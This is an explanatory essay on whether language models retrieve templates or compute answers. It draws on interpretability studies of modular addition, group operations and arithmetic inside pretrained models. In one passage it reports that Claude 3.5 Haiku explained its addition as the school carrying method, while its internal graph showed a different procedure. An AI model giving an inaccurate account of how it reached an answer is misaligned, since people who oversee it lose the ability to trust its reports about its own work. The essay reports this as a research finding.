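# Do learned algorithms and internal world models refute the view that language models retrieve templates?

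## What template retrieval claims, and what kind of mechanism would count against it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Since at least 2022, researchers have disagreed about what these models do when they answer a question that seems to require reasoning. Some hold that the models retrieve a stored pattern that fits the question and adapt it. Others hold that the models learn during training to compute the answer, and cite as evidence mechanisms that researchers have found inside trained networks.

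The equation 37x + 118 = 1265 very probably appears in no training text, so a model that replies "31" has not looked the answer up. But the training text does contain thousands of worked equations of the form ax + b = c, each solved by subtracting b from c and dividing by a. On the retrieval account, the model has stored that pattern and fills in the new numbers. This still leaves 1265 − 118 and 1147 ÷ 37 to do, and the reply "31" doesn't show whether the network computes these results or pieces together likely answers from other subtractions and divisions.

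### The retrieval view

Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on automated planning at Arizona State University, calls what language models do approximate retrieval. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes them as "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each word from a fixed number of words before it. Unlike a database, which returns a stored entry exactly, a language model rebuilds a probable completion word by word, so it is not guaranteed to reproduce even a text from its training data. This mixing and matching accounts for both its apparent creativity and its fabrications. Kambhampati contrasts approximate retrieval with principled reasoning, meaning provably correct procedures that often need extensive search. A correct guess does not count as principled reasoning unless the system can also establish that it is correct.

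The evidence was behavioural. Kambhampati's group gave GPT-4 problems from Blocks World, a standard test domain in which a planner must find the moves that rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30% of them. The group then renamed the actions and objects, which removed the familiar wording but kept the logic of each problem. GPT-4's performance fell sharply, while ordinary planning programs can still solve the renamed problems. The model is long out of date, but changing a problem's wording while keeping its structure is still a good test.

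In 2024, François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, stated the claim in a way that fits the equation better. Using ax + b = c as an example, Chollet granted that language models can solve such problems with a memorized program, but said this was still memorization and retrieval "applied to templates rather than pointwise answers". Chollet said the models could not synthesize a new program on their own, such as by working out how to solve ax + b = c knowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

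This view draws on Chollet's *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), which compares a language model to a database, with two differences. First, the model's contents lie in a continuous space where nearby points have similar meanings, and the model can return a point between two entries that nobody put there. Second, it stores programs as well as facts, in the form of complicated functions that map points in the space to other points. In the request "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the phrase about rewriting in a style is the key that selects a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are the program's inputs. Chollet offered this as one mental model among several.

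Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2025) goes further and makes claims about the network itself. According to the book, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does not encode the exact addition algorithm even after millions of examples. Instead, it estimates answers by interpolating between sums in its training data. The book attributes this to the network being a fixed chain of continuous transformations, which is poorly suited to discrete steps such as carrying a digit. It also argues that language models cannot compose the functions they have stored. Finding an exact addition procedure inside a trained model would refute the first claim, and finding two chained steps would refute the second.

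The behavioural part of Chollet's position has held up badly. Chollet built the ARC-AGI puzzles to resist memorization. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, from which the solver must infer an unfamiliar rule. Chollet (2023), in *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI*, put the best language models' scores at 5 to 10%. In November 2026, *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third, which consists of games without instructions. The textbook's description of language models as "helpless" when faced with something really new no longer fits these systems.

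This does not show that the retrieval view is wrong about the network. The 2024 statement exempted models placed inside a search process, and the textbook credits OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, with "signs of genuine fluid intelligence". Current high scores depend heavily on this kind of extended processing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model turned each unfamiliar game into compact notes on rules and positions, and its best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the test set-up also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Such notes are a written model of the game, and they don't show what happens in a single run of the network, with nothing written down along the way. In a 2023 talk, Chollet raised the same question about the old scores of 5 to 10%. He asked whether they came from crude reasoning, which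 might scale up, or from memorized patterns, which would need patching forever, and a score cannot distinguish between the two.

### Looking inside a transformer

A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. MLP layers transform the vector at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. One run from input to prediction is a forward pass, and the numbers the network computes along the way are its activations.

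Researchers can both read and change these activations. To read them, they train a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. Activations also have so many dimensions that a probe may well match a simple property by accident.

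In an ablation, the researcher removes or neutralizes a component and looks at what the network can no longer do. This is a crude test of whether the network uses that component. Networks spread information over many neurons, and one neuron often contributes to several functions, so damage in one place can disrupt processing in many others.

Interventions are more precise, because they change activations in a way that should produce a particular new output. In Millière and Buckner's example of activation patching, a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is", which it normally completes with "Berlin", but overwrites one component's activations with those from the France run. If the answer becomes "Paris", that component carries information the answer depends on. A probe cannot show this,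 because it does not change the network's output.

Even a clean result of this kind can't distinguish computation from lookup, because a lookup table of countries and their capitals would respond to the patch in the same way. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what the network does with the information, over a range of inputs that no table could plausibly cover.

### Algorithms, heuristics and world models

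An algorithm is a procedure that gives the right output for a whole class of inputs, including inputs that never occurred in training. Chollet's slides contain a short one for addition. It writes both numbers in binary and adds each column without carrying. Separately, it marks the columns where both numbers have a 1 and shifts those marks one place to the left to get the carries. It then repeats both steps on the two results until no carries remain. Starting from 3 and 1, the pair becomes 2 and 2, then 0 and 4, then 4 and 0, so the answer is 4.

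The slides compare this with a list of memorized sums that gives two plus three as 7. That error affects only one sum, whereas an error in the algorithm would make many sums wrong in a regular way. The pattern of a network's errors is therefore a clue to what the network is doing.

A heuristic is a local rule that helps on some range or pattern of inputs but gives the right answer only in combination with others. Two examples are "something near 40 plus something near 60 is near 100" and "a number ending in 1 plus a number ending in 8 ends in 9." Neither can add 41 and 58 alone, but together they point to 99. A network with enough of these rules could get a lot of arithmetic right, and people may disagree about whether the rules together amount to an algorithm.

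A world model, in the sense that matters for this dispute, is an internal representation of the state of whatever the text or moves are about, which the network computes and uses for its predictions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make this exact. Let $w$ be a state of the world and $\alpha(w)$ the input that results from observing it. Cut the network at some layer, and let $f_1$ be the part that turns the input into activations. The activations contain a world model if there is a function $g$ for which

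$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w))),$$

where $\varphi$ is a simple description of the world, such as the position of a robot on a floor plan. The function $g$ must be simple too, typically a linear probe. Without that restriction the definition would be empty, because a complicated enough $g$ could do all the work itself.

A linear probe can still succeed in trivial cases. Suppose a network reads a list of the steps someone takes to the left and right along an endless line, and a linear probe on its activations finds the walker's position. The position is just the number of right steps minus the number of left steps, so a linear probe on the raw list would find it too, and the result doesn't show that the network computed anything. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input. If the line instead has a wall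 at each end, some steps have no effect, so the order of the steps matters and no weighted sum of the moves gives the position. If a linear probe can still read the position from the activations, the network has done some of the computation.

Their next condition concerns the output. A network whose task is to print the position will almost inevitably represent it somewhere, so a world model counts as *emergent* only if no equally simple function recovers it from what the network puts out. (The word has nothing to do here with abilities that appear suddenly during training.)

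Finally, a world model is *causal* if its state determines some aspect of the output. An example is a 2017 network that learned to continue Amazon reviews one character at a time. A single neuron in it tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron controlled the tone without determining the next character, so this world model is causal but incomplete.

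These criteria do not depend on accuracy. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a lookup table of move sequences, but Li and colleagues see little use in saying that it has a model of the game. They count a network as having a world model if it represents the current state, even if it does not simulate the results of possible actions. They admit that these criteria are fairly weak and that a network may combine a world model with assorted heuristics, so a world model in one part of a network does not rule out retrieval in another.

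### Four strengths of the claim

"Retrieval" can mean anything from repeating memorized text to drawing on a store of working programs. The versions of the claim below are ordered from the one that rules out the most to the one that rules out the least.

| Version | What the network stores | What researchers should find inside | What should happen on unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | Particular questions with their answers | A separate trace for each item, with nothing in common between 2 + 2 and 2 + 3 | Failure, apart from lucky guesses |
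| Nearest-neighbour matching | Many examples and a measure of similarity | Activations that group inputs by resemblance, and outputs that blend the neighbours' answers | Accuracy that falls with distance from the training examples |
| Slot-filling templates | Solution patterns with gaps | One part that selects the pattern and another that carries the particulars | Success with new values in an old pattern, failure when no pattern fits |
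| Learned procedures | Functions that compute | Intermediate results that change the answer when someone edits them | Success across a class of inputs, failure when the task needs a procedure not in the store |

Verbatim recall is not a serious candidate for the whole story, and Kambhampati rejects it outright. Nearest-neighbour matching has better support. For some months after ChatGPT's release, according to *Deep Learning with Python*, it replied that 10 kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, which is the right answer to the much more common question about one kilo of each. The Blocks World result leans the same way. If the names of the blocks were only fillers for gaps in a template, new names should have done little harm. (New names for the actions are another matter, since those words may be what selects the template.)

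A single mechanism that handles every input in a class the same way, and whose parts affect the output as predicted, would be strong evidence against the first two versions. It would be evidence against slot-filling only if it also produced the content of the slots, as a network does when it carries out the subtraction in 1265 − 118.

The claim that models retrieve learned procedures is much harder to weaken by finding an algorithm inside one, because the claim predicts that researchers will find procedures. An exact addition algorithm inside a language model would contradict what Chollet's textbook asserts about addition, but Chollet could reply that the model had merely fetched the algorithm. Kambhampati could reply similarly to evidence from fine-tuning (further training on solved problems), which in his view only compiles reasoning into retrieval. A network that combined procedures during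 a run in a way its training data did not supply would be evidence against the view that it merely stores them.

For the equation, researchers could look for an internal value that stands for 1147, the result of the subtraction, and overwrite it with 1110. If the model then answers 30 instead of 31, and the same edit works for other equations with other numbers, the model was dividing a quantity it had just computed. The experiment would not show whether the model had put the two steps together itself or had learned them as a pair.

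## Fully reverse-engineered small networks: modular addition

The most complete account of an algorithm inside a trained transformer is of a network that only does modular addition. Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers between 0 and 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Clocks work the same way with 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task and worked out from its weights how it reached its answers. The input is two numbers and an equals sign. Each number is a single token rather than a string of digits, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the network on a fixed 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set)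 and tested it on the other 70%. The unseen inputs are therefore known exactly, which is rarely true for a language model.

The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on pairs it had not seen. At that point, it had memorized the answers. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking."

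### Adding by rotation

The trained network places the numbers on circles and adds angles. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. With $k = 1$, the numbers go around the circle in order, and with $k = 14$, each number is 14 places past the previous one. The main network in the study uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

First, the embedding (the table that turns each token into its starting vector) supplies the cosine and sine of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$ at each frequency. The attention heads and the MLP layer then combine these into the cosine and sine of the angle for $a + b$. Write $x$ for the angle of $a$ and $y$ for the angle of $b$. School trigonometry gives the cosine of the combined angle as

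$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y,$$

and its sine as

$$\sin(x+y) = \cos x \sin y + \sin x \cos y.$$

A full turn changes neither a cosine nor a sine, so the remainder takes care of itself. Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer $c$ a score,

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each frequency. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero, so every wave in the sum peaks at the right answer.

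With modulus 7, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$, the sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, each step round the circle is about 51.4 degrees. In (cosine, sine) coordinates, 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the coordinates of 2 on the circle. With equal weights, the candidates score as follows.

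| Candidate $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, 2 already scores highest, but 1 and 3 come fairly close. The second wave also peaks at 2 and is low at 1 and 3, so adding it widens 2's lead over them from 0.38 to 1.60. The network converts scores into probabilities, so a narrow lead would leave a lot of probability on wrong answers.

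With 113 candidates, a single wave is much worse at separating them, but all five waves peak together only at the right answer. Frequency 14 alone gives 0.998 to an answer that is off by 8, almost as much as it gives the right one, while frequency 35 gives that same wrong answer −0.990. An answer that is off by 16 still gets more than 0.96 from both, but frequency 52 gives it a negative value.

### Evidence that the network works this way

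Nanda and colleagues offered four lines of evidence. They first looked for periodic patterns using a Fourier transform, which splits any pattern into waves of different frequencies. The embedding had appreciable strength at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those. In a table of arbitrary memorized vectors, the strength would almost certainly have been spread across all 56.

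They then worked out the mechanism from the weights. The map from the MLP neurons to the scores could be approximated using ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the map's size. Along each of those directions, the cosine or sine of $w_k(a+b)$ explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the neurons' combined activity. The formula for the scores explained 95% of the variance across all 1.4 million combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

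Individual neurons also fitted the account, though less closely. For 433 of the 512 neurons, waves of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in activity. Two of the four attention heads multiplied waves of one frequency together, as the identities require, while the other two only amplified the signal.

Finally, the researchers removed or replaced parts of the network and measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. A perfect network would score 0, and blind guessing among 113 answers would score about 4.7.

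| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP output | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP output | 5.27 |

The ablations are the strongest evidence of the four. Removing everything except the waves lowered the loss, whereas it should have ruined the network if the waves were a by-product of some other process. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

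### How the general solution replaced the memorized one

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies mattered, they went back through the training run and measured how much the network relied on them at each stage. They removed the five frequencies and checked the loss on the training pairs. They also removed everything except those frequencies and checked how well the network still performed.

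For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its visible performance hardly changed, but removing the frequencies did more and more damage, even on pairs it had already memorized, because the algorithm was forming alongside the stored answers. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the total size of the weights and the loss on unseen pairs both fell sharply, and the remains of the memorized solution disappeared. The sudden jump in accuracy thus came after the network had built most of the general mechanism.

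Weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, pushed the network to switch. A memorized list needs more weight the more pairs it covers, whereas the rotation algorithm needs the same amount for any number of pairs. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this is why the network eventually dropped the list. Whatever the reason, the same network went from lookup to computation on the same training data, and its accuracy on that data was perfect throughout most of the change.

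### Other procedures for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the rotation algorithm the clock and found a different algorithm, which they called the pizza, in networks trained on addition modulo 59. The clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention can do. When the researchers fixed attention to weight all positions equally, the network learned the pizza.

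The pizza also begins with two points on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between them. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network therefore has only to work out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in, and absolute values are enough for that. The resulting score at each frequency is

$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The second factor is the clock's score. The first shrinks as the two numbers get farther apart on the circle. If they lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet, and even the right answer gets a low score. In the example with modulus 7 and frequency 1, the right answer to 5 + 4 scores 0.90, but the right answer to 5 + 2 scores only 0.22. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one may be close together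 on another. In one network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles gave 91.4%. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in this network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%.

Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the normal attention they kept and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two procedures. Strong attention favoured the clock, and wider networks needed more of it to switch to the clock. Many networks fell outside both categories. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the workings of these networks for later study. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, had found some version of the rotation algorithm in every network that generalized after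 training with weight decay, so the result seems to depend a good deal on the set-up.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of the same, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which allows a number to be identified from its remainders. For example, a number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 must be 8. In the networks, each neuron responds to a set of answers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency, and neurons at different frequencies jointly single out one answer. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, which they confirmed over a wide range of moduli. They also replaced neurons with fitted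 waves in networks of one to four layers, mostly without losing accuracy.

The clock and pizza algorithms both compute the answer from the two numbers instead of looking it up in a list of sums, so it doesn't much matter for the retrieval question which of these descriptions is best.

### Disputes about what counts as an explanation

Modular addition is a simple example of a group, a set of items with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, subject to a few further conditions. The 120 ways to reorder five objects form a more complicated group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on this group and concluded that the networks turn each reordering into a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with each candidate answer. In modular addition the matrices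 are rotations, so the clock would be a special case of this method.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple check on whether a reordering is odd or even. Most neurons seemed to test for membership of subsets called cosets, such as all the reorderings that put object 1 in fifth place, and enough of these tests together identify the answer. Over 99% of the neurons fitted this pattern to some degree. Deleting those that didn't fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks, and the networks responded to several interventions as the coset account predicted.

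Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts described individual neurons correctly but didn't explain how the neurons combined. They repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network where the coset account could not be true and got results in the same direction, so an explanation can pass this kind of test and still be wrong.

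Wu and colleagues set a harder test, in which an explanation must be usable to prove a guarantee of the network's accuracy faster than trying every input. Their combined account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half, many of which departed from the account in ways the researchers could identify. The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any of the networks. Researchers had twice announced that they understood these very small networks, but had missed part of the mechanism both times.

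There may be no single correct explanation of how a network works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched a tiny network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR alone, and each part could be interpreted as a circuit of logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. Two different algorithms also passed tests by intervention. The number of valid explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once.

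Méloux and colleagues did not examine modular addition, where the problem is probably less severe. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise they added, so many explanations will fit, and an algorithm hardly differs from a four-line table. An explanation of modular addition has to fit 113 scores for each of 12,769 inputs. Still, the argument over groups shows that a larger task doesn't remove the ambiguity.

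Researchers can also miss an algorithm that a network has learned. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found waves at every frequency, which suggested that networks had no neat method for multiplying. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the earlier researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. The same is true modulo 7, where 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, or 5.

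Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113 with the settings that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. With the numbers in their usual order, none of the 512 neurons was tuned to a single frequency. When the numbers were reordered by exponent, 496 were, and the embedding had four strong frequencies. The network apparently turns multiplication into addition and then uses the clock algorithm. About 80% of the networks trained from other random starts showed the same pattern. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for addition because it comes from the patterns alone, without ablations. But the pattern appeared only after the reordering, so failing to find an algorithm in a network is poor evidence that the network is retrieving templates.

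### How far this counts against retrieval

A defender of the retrieval view could reply that an algorithm is unusually easy to find in modular addition. There are finitely many inputs, and the network was trained on nearly a third of them. Each number appeared in about 34 training pairs in each position, so the test pairs were new combinations of numbers that had already appeared in training. Generalization did depend on this coverage. The network did not generalize within 40,000 epochs when trained on 10 or 20% of the pairs, and it generalized straight away when trained on 60% or more.

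The dense sampling explains how the network learned the algorithm, but the finished network no longer works from the samples. If it were comparing each question with stored neighbours, it should still have answered at least the training pairs correctly after the five frequencies were deleted. By the end of training, its answers to those pairs depended on the frequencies too.

The reply is stronger for the embedding, which Chughtai and colleagues describe as a memorized lookup table. The network stores the position of each of the 113 numbers on each circle and would have no usable position for a 114th, but it computes how the positions combine. It has learned an algorithm, but only for a small, closed class of inputs.

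This also limits how much the result tells us about Chollet's claim that transformers interpolate between known sums because smooth transformations are bad at discrete steps such as carrying. The clock avoids that difficulty because on a circle the jump from 112 back to 0 is just another small rotation. The result shows that a transformer can learn an exact procedure for a discrete problem by combining smooth transformations, but not that it can learn to carry.

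Without weight decay or some other form of regularization (a training constraint that discourages overfitting), the network kept memorizing. Dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, also led to generalization in some runs, but a different penalty on the weights never did. The same architecture trained on the same data can therefore end up as a lookup table or an algorithm, depending on a training setting. This is a good reason not to assume that a language model computes just because this network does. The dependence on weight decay doesn't make the learned algorithm retrieval, though, since weight decay contains no information about addition. The long delay before generalization isn't essential either. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on five-digit sums and drew new ones at every step, so that it almost never saw the same sum twice, its loss on training and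 test sums fell together.

The most serious limitation is that the network has only one task. That task doesn't require identifying the type of problem, choosing between procedures, or combining them. Chollet's claims about templates and composition concern these abilities, and the experiments don't test them.

Verbatim recall and nearest-neighbour matching are both false descriptions of this network. So is slot-filling without computation, because the network calculates the answer 7 for the modular sum 100 + 20. The result is consistent with the claim that models store learned procedures and run them, and this network is a very clear example. It doesn't settle how a model trained on ordinary text does arithmetic, although researchers have since found related wave patterns in pretrained language models.

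## Arithmetic inside general-purpose language models

Language models learn arithmetic while learning to predict text, and outside researchers rarely know which sums the text contained. Most two-digit sums probably appeared somewhere, so a model that correctly adds 36 and 59 may have stored the answer. Several groups have looked inside pretrained models for an addition algorithm. They studied some of the same models, but some groups described a collection of small rules and others described a version of the clock algorithm from the modular addition networks.

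### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3 on bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used only numbers that the model reads as single tokens, up to about 1,000 for Llama 3. Activation patching on the 8-billion-parameter Llama showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position. MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. These components accounted for 96% of the model's performance, and about 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers were enough.

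Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of each of these neurons against the two input numbers. One neuron is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. They call this a range rule. Other neurons follow modulo rules, which depend on remainders (for example, whether the first number is even), or pattern rules, which depend on particular digits. There are also rules for two equal numbers and for small sets of quotients. For 226 − 68, each neuron whose rule applies slightly raises the score of 158, and together these increases make it the top answer.

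An automatic procedure sorted 91% of the important neurons into these types. It counted a neuron as following a rule if the inputs that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the inputs the rule covered. That threshold is fairly loose, and the researchers had chosen the types by looking at the neurons, so the ablations, in which they switched neurons off, are stronger evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 points from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Switching off the neurons for all the rules that applied to a given problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for unrelated rules.

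Problems that the model got wrong had, on average, more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers.

### Waves and rotations

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260, phrased in words, such as "Put together 15 and 93." The model answered 99.7% of the held-out test questions correctly. Its provisional answers partway through the network were often within 10 of the correct answer but not exact.

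They found that some components favour every answer close to 108, while others favour every even number or every number ending in 8. In Fourier terms, waves with long periods supply the rough size and waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 supply the remainders. Removing either set of waves caused the kind of error this account predicts. Without the long waves in the MLP outputs, accuracy fell to 35.9%, and the model still got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short waves in the attention outputs, accuracy fell to 78.4%, with errors smaller than 6.

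The short waves came from pretraining on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on only the sums, these waves did not appear, accuracy reached only 94.4%, and the wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54% from scratch, but 100% when it started with the pretrained number embeddings.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models, without fine-tuning, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models store a number as a position on a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call this a generalized helix. Under this proposal, the models add two numbers by adding their angles, as in the clock algorithm.

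| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

As with modular addition, a single circle would separate neighbouring numbers poorly. They are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, compared with 36° on the circle with period 10.

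Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the account by running GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and then inserting the helix for the original number. Inserting the helix raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's actual activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. In GPT-J, attention heads carry the two helices to the final position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

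The account leaves much unexplained. When the researchers replaced the most important neurons' inputs with fitted waves, they recovered only about 75% of the performance. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama than in the other two models. On three other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a generic statistical summary of the activations, so the models probably also store other information about numbers.

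The two descriptions overlap. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a modulo rule, and its activity is also a wave that repeats every ten numbers. A range rule and the long waves both give the rough size. Nikankin and colleagues object that waves are only part of a mechanism with many other kinds of rule, which fits the missing 25%. The remaining disagreement is over whether the network builds one representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it, or many neurons independently promote particular answers. The patching results favour a shared representation in GPT-J, but the evidence for one in Llama is weaker.

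### Adding 36 and 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the sum 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It uses attribution graphs, which show how internal features influence one another on a single prompt. The graph shows two parallel paths. One goes from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. The other goes from the last digits to a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths produce the answer, 95.

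The procedure works without a separate carrying step. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a size estimate within about five of the answer leaves only one candidate. However, when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. The graph for that conversation showed the same two paths.

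The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active just before the end time, minute 45, of a period that had started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active in citations of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the publication year, 1995, is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

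The model also used the result of an addition as an intermediate step. Given (4 + 5) × 3, it answered 27. The features for 4 + 5 promoted 9 as the answer, but they also fed later features that used the 9 in the multiplication.

This is strong evidence that the model does not store a separate answer for each sum or a separate template for each kind of text. The path for the last digit is still a lookup, since the model has memorized the last digit of the sum for each pair of digits, as schoolchildren do. Lindsey and colleagues do not know how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition, and that step may well depend on stored patterns.

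### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

If a model had separate templates for equations and word problems, different neurons should do the arithmetic in each. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in three Llama 3 models by posing the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, 2026). They ranked the neurons separately for each format and found a small set that ranked highly in all three. Removing this set disrupted the calculation, while removing the other MLP neurons in the later layers left it largely intact.

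They then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. The result shows that the model can use the same neurons in the failing format, and that the fault lies in what reaches them or how they respond. It doesn't show that these neurons calculate the answer, because the copied activations probably already contained it.

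The rules can also fail in predictable ways. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models which of two quantities was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. An exact procedure would convert both to the same unit. The models were accurate when the quantities were far apart but much less accurate when they were close.

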